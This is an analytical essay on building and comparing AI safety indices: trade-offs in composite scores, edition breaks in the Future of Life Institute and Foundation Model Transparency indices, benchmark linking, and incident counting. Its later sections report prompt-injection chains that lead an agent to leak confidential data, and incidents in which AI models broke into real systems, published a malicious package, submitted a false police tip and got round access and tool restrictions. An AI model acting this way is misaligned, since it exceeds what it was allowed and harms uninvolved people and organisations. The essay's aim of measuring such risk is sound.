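The economist Martin Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, asked how much extra income would make up for one lost year of life expectancy. The answer follows from the formula. UNDP set the minimums at 20 years and $163 a year, and used the logarithm of income. One extra year raises L by a fraction of 1/(life expectancy − 20). With income G, one dollar less lowers Y by a fraction of 1/(G·ln(G/163)). The index stays the same when the two percentage changes cancel out, so:

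price of a year of life = G·ln(G/163) / (life expectancy − 20)

In UNDP's worked example, China has an income of $7,263 and a life expectancy of 73.5 years, so one more year of life expectancy would offset a loss of about $515 in income. With the same data and limits, an arithmetic mean would put that figure at about $750. Under an arithmetic mean, the figure is roughly 10% of income in every country.

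Ravallion calculated that the index's implied price for an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe was $0.51 in annual income per person. A policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would therefore have counted as progress in human development. In the richest countries the price was about $9,000, over 17,000 times as high, although incomes were only 460 times as high. Zimbabwe's price was so low because the price depends on the logarithm of a country's income divided by the index's minimum income. UNDP had set that minimum at $163, Zimbabwe's own income in 2008, so the country was barely above it and the logarithm was close to zero. For a country with an income of $175, lowering the minimum to $100 would make the price about eight times as high.

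In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez replied for UNDP that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to lead the lives they value, not their welfare. He said the ratio of 17,000 reflected how little extra income adds to capabilities in rich countries. He also argued that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should care more about health than it did before, and that the old formula didn't allow for this.

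In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) pointed out that substitutability is itself a matter of trade-offs, so UNDP could not change the formula to improve substitutability and also dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant. He agreed that unlimited substitution was a flaw, but preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which averages the components after raising each to a power between 0 and 1. That index has diminishing returns but does not fall to zero when one component does.

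Ravallion was right that every such formula sets how much of a gain on one component offsets a loss on another, whatever its publisher says it measures. However, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that his alternative, Chakravarty's indices, has more sensible trade-offs than UNDP's indices but produces less sensible rankings. Later versions of UNDP's formula also narrowed the gap between countries' trade-offs. Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018), in *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, calculated that under the 2016 formula a year of life offset 6.2% of income in Haiti and 9.3% in Austria.

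An AI index that replaced its average with a geometric mean would have the same problem. Its publisher could calculate, at several positions on the scale, how many points of jailbreak resistance offset the loss of one point of control, and check whether anyone would defend those rates.

### Rules without exchange rates

Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo proposed a form of outranking that avoids fixing, as an average does, how much gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. For each pair of countries, A and B, they add up the weights of the indicators on which A beats B, then the weights of those on which B beats A. They then compare every possible ranking of all the countries and choose the one with the most total weight in its favor across the pairs.

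Caperna lists the method's advantages: the weights express importance directly, the indicators need no common scale, and extreme values have no special effect. It also works on letter grades without turning them into points. In the July index, Alibaba Cloud has the same grades as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, so it would rank higher under this method, but the Future of Life Institute put Z.ai ahead by 0.01 points.

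Such a method is non-compensatory in the sense that a big gain on one risk can't offset a loss on another. But several small gains together can outweigh an enormous loss. If three risks each fell from 1,000 expected deaths to 999 and a fourth rose from 1,000 to a million, the result with equal weights would be three to one that things had become safer. Some outranking methods therefore add a veto for very large losses, and someone has to decide how large a loss must be to trigger it. Caperna also warns that the approach works poorly when there are few units to compare, and a yearly trend has very few.

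Environmental economists have a similar dispute about what a country owes to later generations. Supporters of weak sustainability hold that other forms of capital can substitute for natural capital, while supporters of strong sustainability hold that they can't (Neumayer, 2013, *Weak versus strong sustainability*). Under the weak view, a country may use up a forest if it invests enough of the proceeds in factories or schools, but under the strong view it must preserve the forest itself.

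More evidence may not settle this dispute. Neumayer (2025), in *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, argues that it depends on beliefs about future substitution and technical progress that nobody can falsify. People who expect future AI systems to solve the problem of control have a similar reason to accept weaker control now in return for other benefits, but the loss may be permanent if they are wrong.

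### When harms add, multiply or depend on the weakest route

The right combining rule depends partly on how the harm comes about. Separate routes to harm add. If chatbots give dangerous medical advice and AI agents damage power grids, then:

total expected harm = p₁·s₁ + p₂·s₂

where p is the yearly probability of each kind of event and s is its average severity. The sum is correct even if the two events tend to happen together, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. It fails only if the combination does extra damage, as when a grid failure leaves hospitals unable to treat people who followed the bad advice. A builder can then add the combination as a separate term.

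When harm requires several steps in sequence, the probabilities of those steps multiply. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses a method adapted from the nuclear and space industries to trace harm through chains of causes. In one of its examples, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the files that an AI agent consults. The agent later retrieves the document and follows the instructions, forwarding confidential data.

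Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 such documents a year. The agent's system accepts 20% of them, the agent retrieves half of those, and it obeys 10% of the ones it retrieves:

expected leaks = 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 10

If developers halve the rate at which the agent obeys hidden instructions, but its system starts accepting twice as many documents, the number of leaks stays the same. On a single route, halving one failure rate offsets doubling another, so a geometric mean of the failure rates tracks the risk. That mean correctly falls to zero if the agent never obeys hidden instructions, because nothing leaks by this route, however bad the other barriers are. In a geometric mean of safety scores, by contrast, a single zero gives the whole system the lowest possible score.

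Each probability has to assume that the earlier barriers have already failed. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if the same jailbreaks get past both. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can split a power grid into parts with known failure rates but can't easily do this with a neural network, and that an AI system may discover ways to fail that no one included in the diagram.

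Several of the Future of Life Institute's domains are successive barriers of this kind. Testing prevents harm only if somebody acts on the results. The institute reports that xAI has no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to a release decision, and that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers. Better tests may therefore achieve little at a company where nobody can stop a release, but they raise an average score by the same amount at every company.

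Deliberate attackers can look for the weakest route. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 10% of the time on each of five equally capable models. A year later, the rate is 2% on four of them and 20% on the fifth. The average has fallen to 5.6%, but an attacker who knows which model to choose now succeeds twice as often as before. If a share a of attackers find the weakest model and the rest choose at random:

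success rate = (1 − a)·5.6% + a·20%

This is more than the original 10% whenever a is above about 31%. The maximum is close to right for expert attackers, who can try every model, but the average is better for careless or impulsive attackers, who use whatever chatbot they already have.

A calculation of total harm would therefore multiply along each route, take the worst route open to each attacker, and add the results for separate attackers and for accidents. In the earlier example, accidents and misuse are separate sources of harm, so their harms should be added, and expected deaths rise by 25%.

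### The case for adding expected harm

A strong moral argument for adding risks together is that a death counts the same whatever caused it. People who refuse to trade one risk against another still make such trades when they divide money and staff, and they are likely to make them inconsistently. A research team that could prevent either 500 expected deaths from accidents or 100 from misuse should not choose misuse just because it is expected to cause more deaths in total.

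The maximum can also give absurd results. Suppose expected deaths from accidents fall from 1,000 to zero while expected deaths from misuse rise from 1,000 to 1,001. By the maximum rule, AI has become more dangerous, even though total expected deaths have fallen by 999.

An index that adds up expected harms can still give catastrophe great weight. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's review panel, told the Future of Life Institute that he wants proof that companies can get the annual risk of losing control down to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He complained that they instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. If loss of control would kill all eight billion people alive, Russell's limit amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. A one in ten chance, spread evenly over a century, amounts to about eight million a year.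 Adding the risks would in principle let a gain on one offset a loss on another, but on that estimate no plausible reduction in harm from chatbot accidents could offset even a modest rise in the risk of losing control.

### The case against offsets

An irreversible loss of control differs from a series of accidents that kills as many people on average. After an accident, survivors can find the cause, compensate victims and change the system. Extinction would leave nobody to do this and would also prevent every later life. If only people alive today count, a yearly chance of one in eight million that everyone dies comes to 1,000 expected deaths, the same as 1,000 certain deaths from accidents. Someone who favors adding the risks together can give extinction a much higher severity, but that figure then depends mostly on how much future people matter, which no test of an AI model can establish.

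Russell's demand suggests a different rule, an absolute limit on catastrophic risk that no gain elsewhere can offset. An index could first check whether the risk is below the limit and add up the other harms only if it is. With a limit of one in a hundred million a year, a strict version of this rule would favour a world with a risk of 0.99 in a hundred million over one with 1.01 in a hundred million, even if the first had 10,000 more deaths from accidents. That is awkward, because the difference in catastrophic risk amounts to only 1.6 expected deaths.

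The practical argument for a fixed limit is that people under pressure can always find a gain to offset a loss. The Future of Life Institute reports that several leading developers have made their commitments conditional on what competitors do, and its reviewers feared a collective race to the bottom. A company that may trade safety in one area for safety in another can keep improving whatever is easiest and call the total progress. A fixed limit prevents this, but it also leads to some bad decisions in cases near the limit.

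Offsets are also harder to justify when different people bear the risks. Better safeguards for a chatbot's users don't help civilians who never chose to use AI but are endangered by its military use. The Future of Life Institute's grade for current harms covers both groups. It raised Anthropic's grade to a B-, and its reviewers praised the company's benchmark results and limits on domestic surveillance but criticised "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The domain had also gained two indicators since December, so the higher grade may not reflect a change in conduct.

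Finally, the larger term may be mostly guesswork. Suppose better engineering saves 500 people a year from accidents, while more capable models add somewhere between 10 and 100,000 expected deaths from misuse, with every order of magnitude equally likely. There is then a 42% chance of a net reduction in deaths, but the average result is a net increase of more than 10,000. If the top of the range were 10,000 instead, the average net increase would be about 950. The result depends mainly on the least certain number in the calculation. For such cases, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for both likelihood and severity. Bands may show that one risk is far larger than another, but they can't show that two changes cancel out.

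This uncertainty is a good reason to report accidents, misuse and loss of control separately, especially since Concordia AI has found diverging trends for misuse and loss of control. Adding harms together makes the most sense when they are reasonably well measured, can be reversed or compensated, and fall on much the same people.

Most existing indices add grades or test scores rather than expected harms. So even someone who fully accepts the case for adding expected harms has no reason to think that Anthropic's lower grades for risk assessment and information sharing cancel out its higher grades in the other four domains.

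## Comparing one edition of an index with the next

Publishers often have good reasons to change an index's indicators, companies or graders between editions, but each change can cause a break in the series, a jump or drop that comes from the measurement and not from AI. (New laws on reporting incidents do the same to incident counts.)

### Breaks in the Future of Life Institute's index

The number of companies and the number of reviewers have both changed in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

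| Edition | Companies | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 7 |

Between the last two editions, the average score fell by 0.28 points, from 1.56 to 1.27. For the eight companies in both editions, it fell by 0.16. The remaining 0.12 comes from adding Mistral. Most of the 0.16 comes from xAI and DeepSeek, and the average of the other six fell by 0.04.

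The July edition kept all 35 indicators from December and added two on current harms, one about major safety incidents and one about military use. These additions do not appear to have pulled the scores down. When letter grades are converted to points, the eight companies' average for current harms rose by about 0.08. The averages fell in risk assessment (by 0.59), governance (0.41) and information sharing (0.30), where the indicators did not change.

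Reviewers can become stricter even if the indicators don't change. For the July edition, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators, and it gave reviewers a summary of new AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It told them not to treat the laws as a grading scale, but the summary may still have raised their expectations. The evidence available to reviewers also changed. Meta, whose score rose, answered the July survey after skipping the one in December, while xAI answered in December but not in July.

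A rising standard is sometimes justified. A safety plan that was adequate for a simple chatbot may be inadequate for a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. If the index measures whether precautions match the danger, the same plan should get a lower grade as models become more capable, but if it measures how much companies do, the grade should stay the same. Readers can't interpret a fall without knowing which of these the reviewers meant to measure.

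The panel also changed between December and July. Robert Trager joined, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left. If three of four reviewers give a company a C in one domain and the fourth gives it a D, replacing the fourth with someone who gives a C raises the domain score from 1.75 to 2 and the overall score by 0.04. OpenAI's overall score fell by less than that, 0.03 points, but its grade dropped from C+ to C, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and kept its C.

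Benchmarks also can't show much improvement once models score near the maximum. If a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a test, its successors can gain at most one more point, however much better they are. If the publisher then switches to a harder test, scores drop even though no model has become worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI benchmarks hit their ceiling within years or even months.

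### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has had larger breaks between editions. Researchers from Stanford and other universities use it to score how much AI companies disclose about their main models, with one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. The topics include training data, computing power, risk tests and usage.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
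| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who gathered the evidence | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same indicators and scoring standard as the 2023 edition, but relied on reports requested from companies instead of researchers' searches for public information. The new information that companies published in the process added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. AI21 Labs went from 25 points to 75 with the same model. The improvement was real, since the public gained this information. But because the method changed, the 2024 scores also reflected what companies would disclose when asked, not only what researchers could find.

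*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then revised the questions. A company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. Other questions became easier, for example by covering only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

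The average fell by 17 points. Stanford HAI (2025) announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, although the text mentioned the change in criteria. Wan and colleagues list changes in the indicators, companies, reporting methods and disclosures as possible causes, but they don't estimate how much of the fall comes from worse practice and how much from harder questions.

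The published scores do show how much comes from the change of companies:

| Group | Average | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 | – |
| The nine that stayed, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Almost two thirds of the fall therefore comes from companies leaving and joining. The other 6.1 points come from a mix of changes in practice, questions and reporting. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Of the nine companies that stayed in the index, Anthropic and Mistral no longer wrote their own reports. The average score of the other seven fell by just under 2 points, because large gains by IBM and Writer nearly made up for losses at the other five.

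Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those that companies wrote. Researchers can't report what only the company knows, but part of this gap is probably real, since the companies that wrote no report also did worse on six indicators that anyone could check from public material (3.5 points against 4.6).

Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. But these cases aren't enough to work out how many of the 17 points are due to reduced openness.

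### Scoring the old evidence again

The most direct way to make two editions comparable is to apply the newer edition's indicators to evidence from the earlier date. The publisher would retrieve that evidence, use the same indicators and standards for both dates, and have the same people grade both sets, ideally without knowing which is older. It would then calculate both scores with the same weights and compare only companies that appear in both editions.

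The Future of Life Institute could have its reviewers regrade the December evidence with the two new indicators included. This would be fairly easy, since 35 of the 37 indicators are the same and the institute has published the evidence for each edition. Regrading would also show whether the reviewers' standards had shifted.

This method assumes that the old evidence is enough to answer the new questions. That is doubtful for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, because a company that said nothing about a topic in 2024 might have disclosed information if asked. Similarly, the publisher may be unable to run new tests on an old model that the developer has withdrawn. A fixed list of questions also goes out of date, so the publisher has to repeat the work every time it adds a new risk.

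### Chain-linking

Statistical offices face the same problem with consumer price indices, because people stop buying some products and start buying others. They handle it with a method called chain-linking. When an office changes the basket of goods, it prices both baskets for one period. It uses the old basket to measure price changes up to that period and the new one from then on.

Suppose a safety index switches to harder tests in its second year and runs both sets that year:

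| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests | 50 | 60 | – |
| New tests | – | 40 | 44 |
| Linked by ratios | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| Linked by differences | 50 | 60 | 64 |

Suppose an index scores 60 in one edition and 44 in the next, which uses new tests. If the earlier edition would have scored 40 on the new tests, the score has risen by 4 points, or 10%. Linking the editions by ratio gives the new one a score of 60 × 1.1 = 66, while adding the difference gives 60 + 4 = 64. Price indices use ratios because a price of zero has a clear meaning. Adding the difference makes more sense for safety grades, which usually have no meaningful zero, but it assumes that a point on the new tests represents as much safety as a point on the old ones.

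Chain-linking also keeps a newly added company from distorting the trend. The Future of Life Institute could compare the original eight companies from December to July, then all nine, including Mistral, from July to the next edition. Mistral would affect the trend only if its own score changed.

The method needs an overlap, a date on which the publisher scores the same companies or models with both versions. Wan and colleagues reported no such overlap for 2024 and 2025, and Concordia AI would need one to connect its old and new risk indices. Errors can also build up when weights change. Suppose two indicators move from 40 and 80 to 80 and 40, then back again. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first step raises the index by 16 points. With equal weights, the second step leaves it unchanged, so the index ends up 16 points higher even though both indicators are back where they started.

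### Linking tests through the models that took them

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the general ability of AI models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks of very different difficulty. No single model has to take every test. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which resembles item response theory, a set of techniques for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of test questions together. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability a and the benchmark's difficulty d:

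score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(a − d)))

Here k determines how steeply the score rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A simplified example with k = 2 for both tests shows how the link works:

| Model | Old test (d = 0) | New test (d = 1) | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Second | 88% | 50% | 1 |
| Third | 98% | 88% | 2 |

The second model's scores on both tests show how much harder the new one is, which makes the first and third models comparable. This also corrects for the old test's ceiling. The third model scores only 10 points higher than the second on the old test, but its gain in ability is as large as the second model's gain over the first.

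Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models add little overlap, and estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. They also set its slope to 1.

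Epoch's published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A 20-point rise is therefore as large as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the scale isn't tied to anything outside the tests, which lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the index harder to interpret.

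The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on Epoch's data. *Messier* (2026) reports that a simpler model, fitted to another collection of results, ranked 74 AI models in a similar order (a correlation of 0.84). But a similar order doesn't confirm the size of the gaps between models, which a trend depends on.

Linking of this kind assumes that one number can represent ability and that a test's difficulty stays the same, but neither is quite true. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. If questions leak into training data, an old test becomes easier, which distorts the comparison. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services adjusted for quality, therefore tests the benchmarks that connect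 older and newer models and repeats the calculation with a different set of benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets aside questions that the three strongest models all answer correctly, and keeps the estimated difficulty of the rest fixed so that results stay on one scale.

### Safeguards and improving attackers

A mathematics question doesn't get harder after someone writes it, but attacks on safeguards improve as people discover new jailbreaks. If attackers and safeguards both get better, a test that uses each year's best attacks can show no change at all. Here are imaginary success rates for attacks on two models:

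| | Attacks from 2025 | Attacks from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model from 2025 | 10% | 40% |
| Model from 2026 | 2% | 10% |

The newer model is clearly better protected against either set of attacks. But testing each model only with attacks from its own year gives 10% both times. To separate the progress of defenders from that of attackers, evaluators also have to run old attacks on new models or new attacks on old models.

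Rerunning old attacks on new models can mislead, because developers can train a model to resist known attacks without making it resist unfamiliar ones. Running new attacks on old models is difficult because those models may no longer be available with their original filters. A new kind of attack can also work best on the model that best resisted the old ones, and then no single number describes each model's resistance. Assuming a single number is less justified for safety than for ability, since safety benchmarks often rank models differently.

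The right comparison also depends on what the index is for. An index meant to show whether developers have built better safeguards should use the same attacks in each edition. But people exposed to misuse face today's attackers, so the two 10% figures matter more to them, and correcting for better attacks would understate their risk.

### How large a change has to be

Even without breaks, scores vary because graders disagree. Outsiders can't measure this disagreement from the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades, but an example shows how much it could matter. If k reviewers grade each of the six domains, their grades have a standard deviation of s, and their errors are independent, disagreement alone will rarely produce a change in a company's score larger than:

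1.96 × √2 × s / √(6k)

The factor 1.96 covers 95% of cases, and √2 accounts for errors in both editions. With four reviewers per domain and a standard deviation of 0.7 (about two grade steps), the threshold is 0.40. Only the falls at xAI (0.52) and DeepSeek (0.55) exceed it, while Meta's rise of 0.22 is below it.

Six of the seven July reviewers also graded in December. This may lower the threshold, because a reviewer who is always strict affects both editions alike. But if one of four reviewers in every domain became 0.7 points stricter with every company, the average would fall by about 0.18, which is more than the actual fall of 0.16 for the eight companies.

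Sampling error matters when a few companies or test questions stand for a larger group. If the eight companies are a sample of the industry, a 95% interval for the average change runs from a fall of 0.38 to a rise of 0.06, so the index doesn't establish that the industry got worse. This error doesn't apply if the reader is interested only in those eight. In a benchmark, the questions are the sample. If one model refuses 90% of 500 harmful prompts and its successor refuses 92% of another 500, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.5 points, so the improvement could be chance. With 5,000 prompts each, the margin is about 1.1 points. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the margin further.

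In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, two people score every indicator separately and then settle their differences. They disagreed on about 15 indicators per company in 2024 and 11 in 2025. If they had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, changes of up to about 5 points in a company's score between the two years could be due to chance. Amazon's fall of 2 points is well within that margin, Anthropic's fall of 5 is at its edge, and Meta's fall of 29 is far outside it. The scorers settled their disagreements through discussion, so the true margin is probably smaller.

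Appeals had a larger effect. In 2025, companies could correct or add information after seeing their initial results. Their scores then rose by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company that puts less effort into its appeal than the year before could therefore lose 10 points without becoming more secretive in its everyday practice.

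## Counting incidents and harm

An index could count the harm that AI has actually done instead of scoring practices or test results. Such a count would be closer to what people care about. But an incident enters the count only if somebody notices it, reports it and attributes it to AI, so the count can rise or fall even when AI stays equally dangerous.

### Three databases

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and covers cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. People submit cases, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), this review makes the records more reliable but slows the work, and coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

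The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a fully automated process. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model compares each new case with the ten most similar existing ones and merges those that match.

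According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort 1,600 cases from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. The tracker adds no cases of its own. The Initiative reports that the tracker's ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
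|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Submissions | News articles | AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies them | Human editors | Language models | A language model |
| Latest count | 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 | 435 incidents in January 2026; six-month average of 326 a month | 1,600 over all years |

At 326 incidents a month, the OECD would record about 3,900 a year, almost 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database. Because the counts differ so much, the size of either one is a poor measure of how much harm AI does. Both have risen steeply, though, and readers tend to take the rise as a trend in safety.

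### Why the count rises

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = N × p × r

N is the number of uses, p is the probability that a use leads to an incident, and r is the share of incidents that end up in the database. Only p describes how safe each use is. The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database between 2024 and 2025 fits very different changes in p:

| Change in use | Change in share recorded | Implied change in incidents per use |
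|---|---|---|
| None | None | +55% |
| Doubles | None | −22% |
| Doubles | Rises by half | −48% |
| Doubles | Falls by half | +55% |

The case in the last row could happen if AI incidents become so common that journalists stop writing about them, or if a small team of editors can't keep up.

The editors' choices affect r. The database added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, an increase of 36%. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of the new entries came from a deliberate search through older local news in Kosovo. Without the 15 entries from that search, the increase would be 22%. Only about a third of the first 122 entries added from May to July concern events in those months, and one concerns an event from 2020. Atherton, who edits the database, warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

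Duplicates can also inflate a count. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. A story that stays in the news for months can therefore be counted more than once. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. An OECD entry about the break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, so it may be a second record of the same news.

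This could reasonably be counted as one, four or seven incidents, or more if each victim counts separately. The OECD entry lists break-ins at three organisations as one case. Anthropic first counted three incidents and later found a fourth, and the four consisted of seven test runs. In one run, the model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The OECD's definition includes indirect harm and violations of intellectual property rights. Recent entries in the AI Incident Database range from a deadly strike on an Iranian school, reportedly involving an AI targeting system, to a college graduation where a name-reading system skipped some of the graduates. One entry covers Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users, and another covers a scam in which someone sent a couple an AI-generated picture of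 their missing puppy. Many cases are also hard to classify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

Severity ratings and categories make the totals more informative. In the MIT tracker, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Shares don't change if the press reports every kind of incident more often. But a category's share can fall while its number of incidents stays about the same. If unreliable systems caused 30% of 233 incidents in one year and 20% of 362 in the next, they would have caused about 70 incidents in the first year and 72 in the second.

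Surveys don't depend on journalists to report incidents. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organisation had had an AI incident, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among the organisations that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So the survey gives no evidence that incidents spread to more organisations, though some may have had more of them. Because it covers only organisations, it also misses much of what the databases record, such as deepfake scams against private individuals.

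### Incidents per use

Suppose incidents rise by 50% in a year while use triples. The incident rate per use halves (1.5 / 3 = 0.5), but total harm rises by 50% if the average incident is as severe as before.

Road safety statistics report both total deaths and deaths per mile driven. In the United States, annual road deaths roughly quadrupled from about 13,000 in 1921 to about 55,000 in 1972, while deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 to about 4. In 2020, Americans drove about 11% fewer miles than in 2019, but deaths rose from about 36,000 to 39,000, so deaths per mile rose by about a fifth. The death count alone understates how much more dangerous driving became that year.

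These comparisons work because the authorities record nearly every road death and estimate mileage from traffic counters. A similar comparison is possible for robotaxis, because Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. The latest batch in the AI Incident Database includes at least six entries about Waymo, and a researcher could divide such incidents by miles. For chatbots and agents, the public has little more than rough user counts, which measure exposure poorly because one person may ask for a recipe while another leaves an agent working overnight. For agents, hours of work would be a better denominator than conversations. The test runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

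Developers hold the logs that could supply one. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work. The UK AI Security Institute separately found that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Together these figures show how much a rate depends on its denominator:

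| Denominator | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of one model in the institute's cyber tests | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| About 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The first row covers different events from the other two, and in those tests the internet connection was deliberate and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The third row has the lowest rate largely because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. If Anthropic added another 481 million harmless transcripts, the rate would halve. An index therefore needs to divide incidents by opportunities for the harm in question, and define those opportunities the same way every year. It would also need a separate rate for each use, because a shift from chatbots to autonomous agents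 could raise the overall rate even if both became safer.

### Incidents discovered late

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody outside Anthropic could have reported the incident in July, because nobody who saw the tip knew an AI model had sent it.

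Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching webpages

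Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and presented the report as part of an effort to publish such findings more often. An incident count for 2026 will therefore be higher partly because Anthropic searched its records and disclosed what it found, while a developer that never searches can report no incidents even if some occurred.

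Even a determined search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for break-ins during cyber tests overlooked a set of transcripts, and the company did not discover a January 2026 incident until August. Until then, the known count for January was zero, although at least one incident had occurred.

Delays like this make the most recent period look safer than it was. Insurers have the same problem with claims that customers file years after an accident, and they correct for it by using past delays. If only half of a year's incidents usually come to light by the end of that year, a first count of 100 suggests a final total of about 200. A simpler method is to compare counts taken the same length of time after each year ended, such as twelve months. Both methods assume that delays stay about the same. If developers start to detect incidents faster, the insurers' method will overestimate the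 latest year's total.

### What reporting laws add to the count

Reporting laws could make incident counts more complete, but they also make it hard to compare counts from before and after they take effect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and urge California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

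Suppose the true number of serious incidents falls from 500 to 300 in a year, while a new law raises the share that developers report from 20% to 60%. The recorded number rises from 100 to 180. Someone who didn't know about the law would conclude that AI had become more dangerous.

Reporting deadlines also affect the count. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December, New York's deadline falls on 23 December and California's on 4 January, so the two states can count the same incident in different years. Adding their figures would count it twice. A shorter deadline probably also produces more preliminary reports that turn out to be false alarms.

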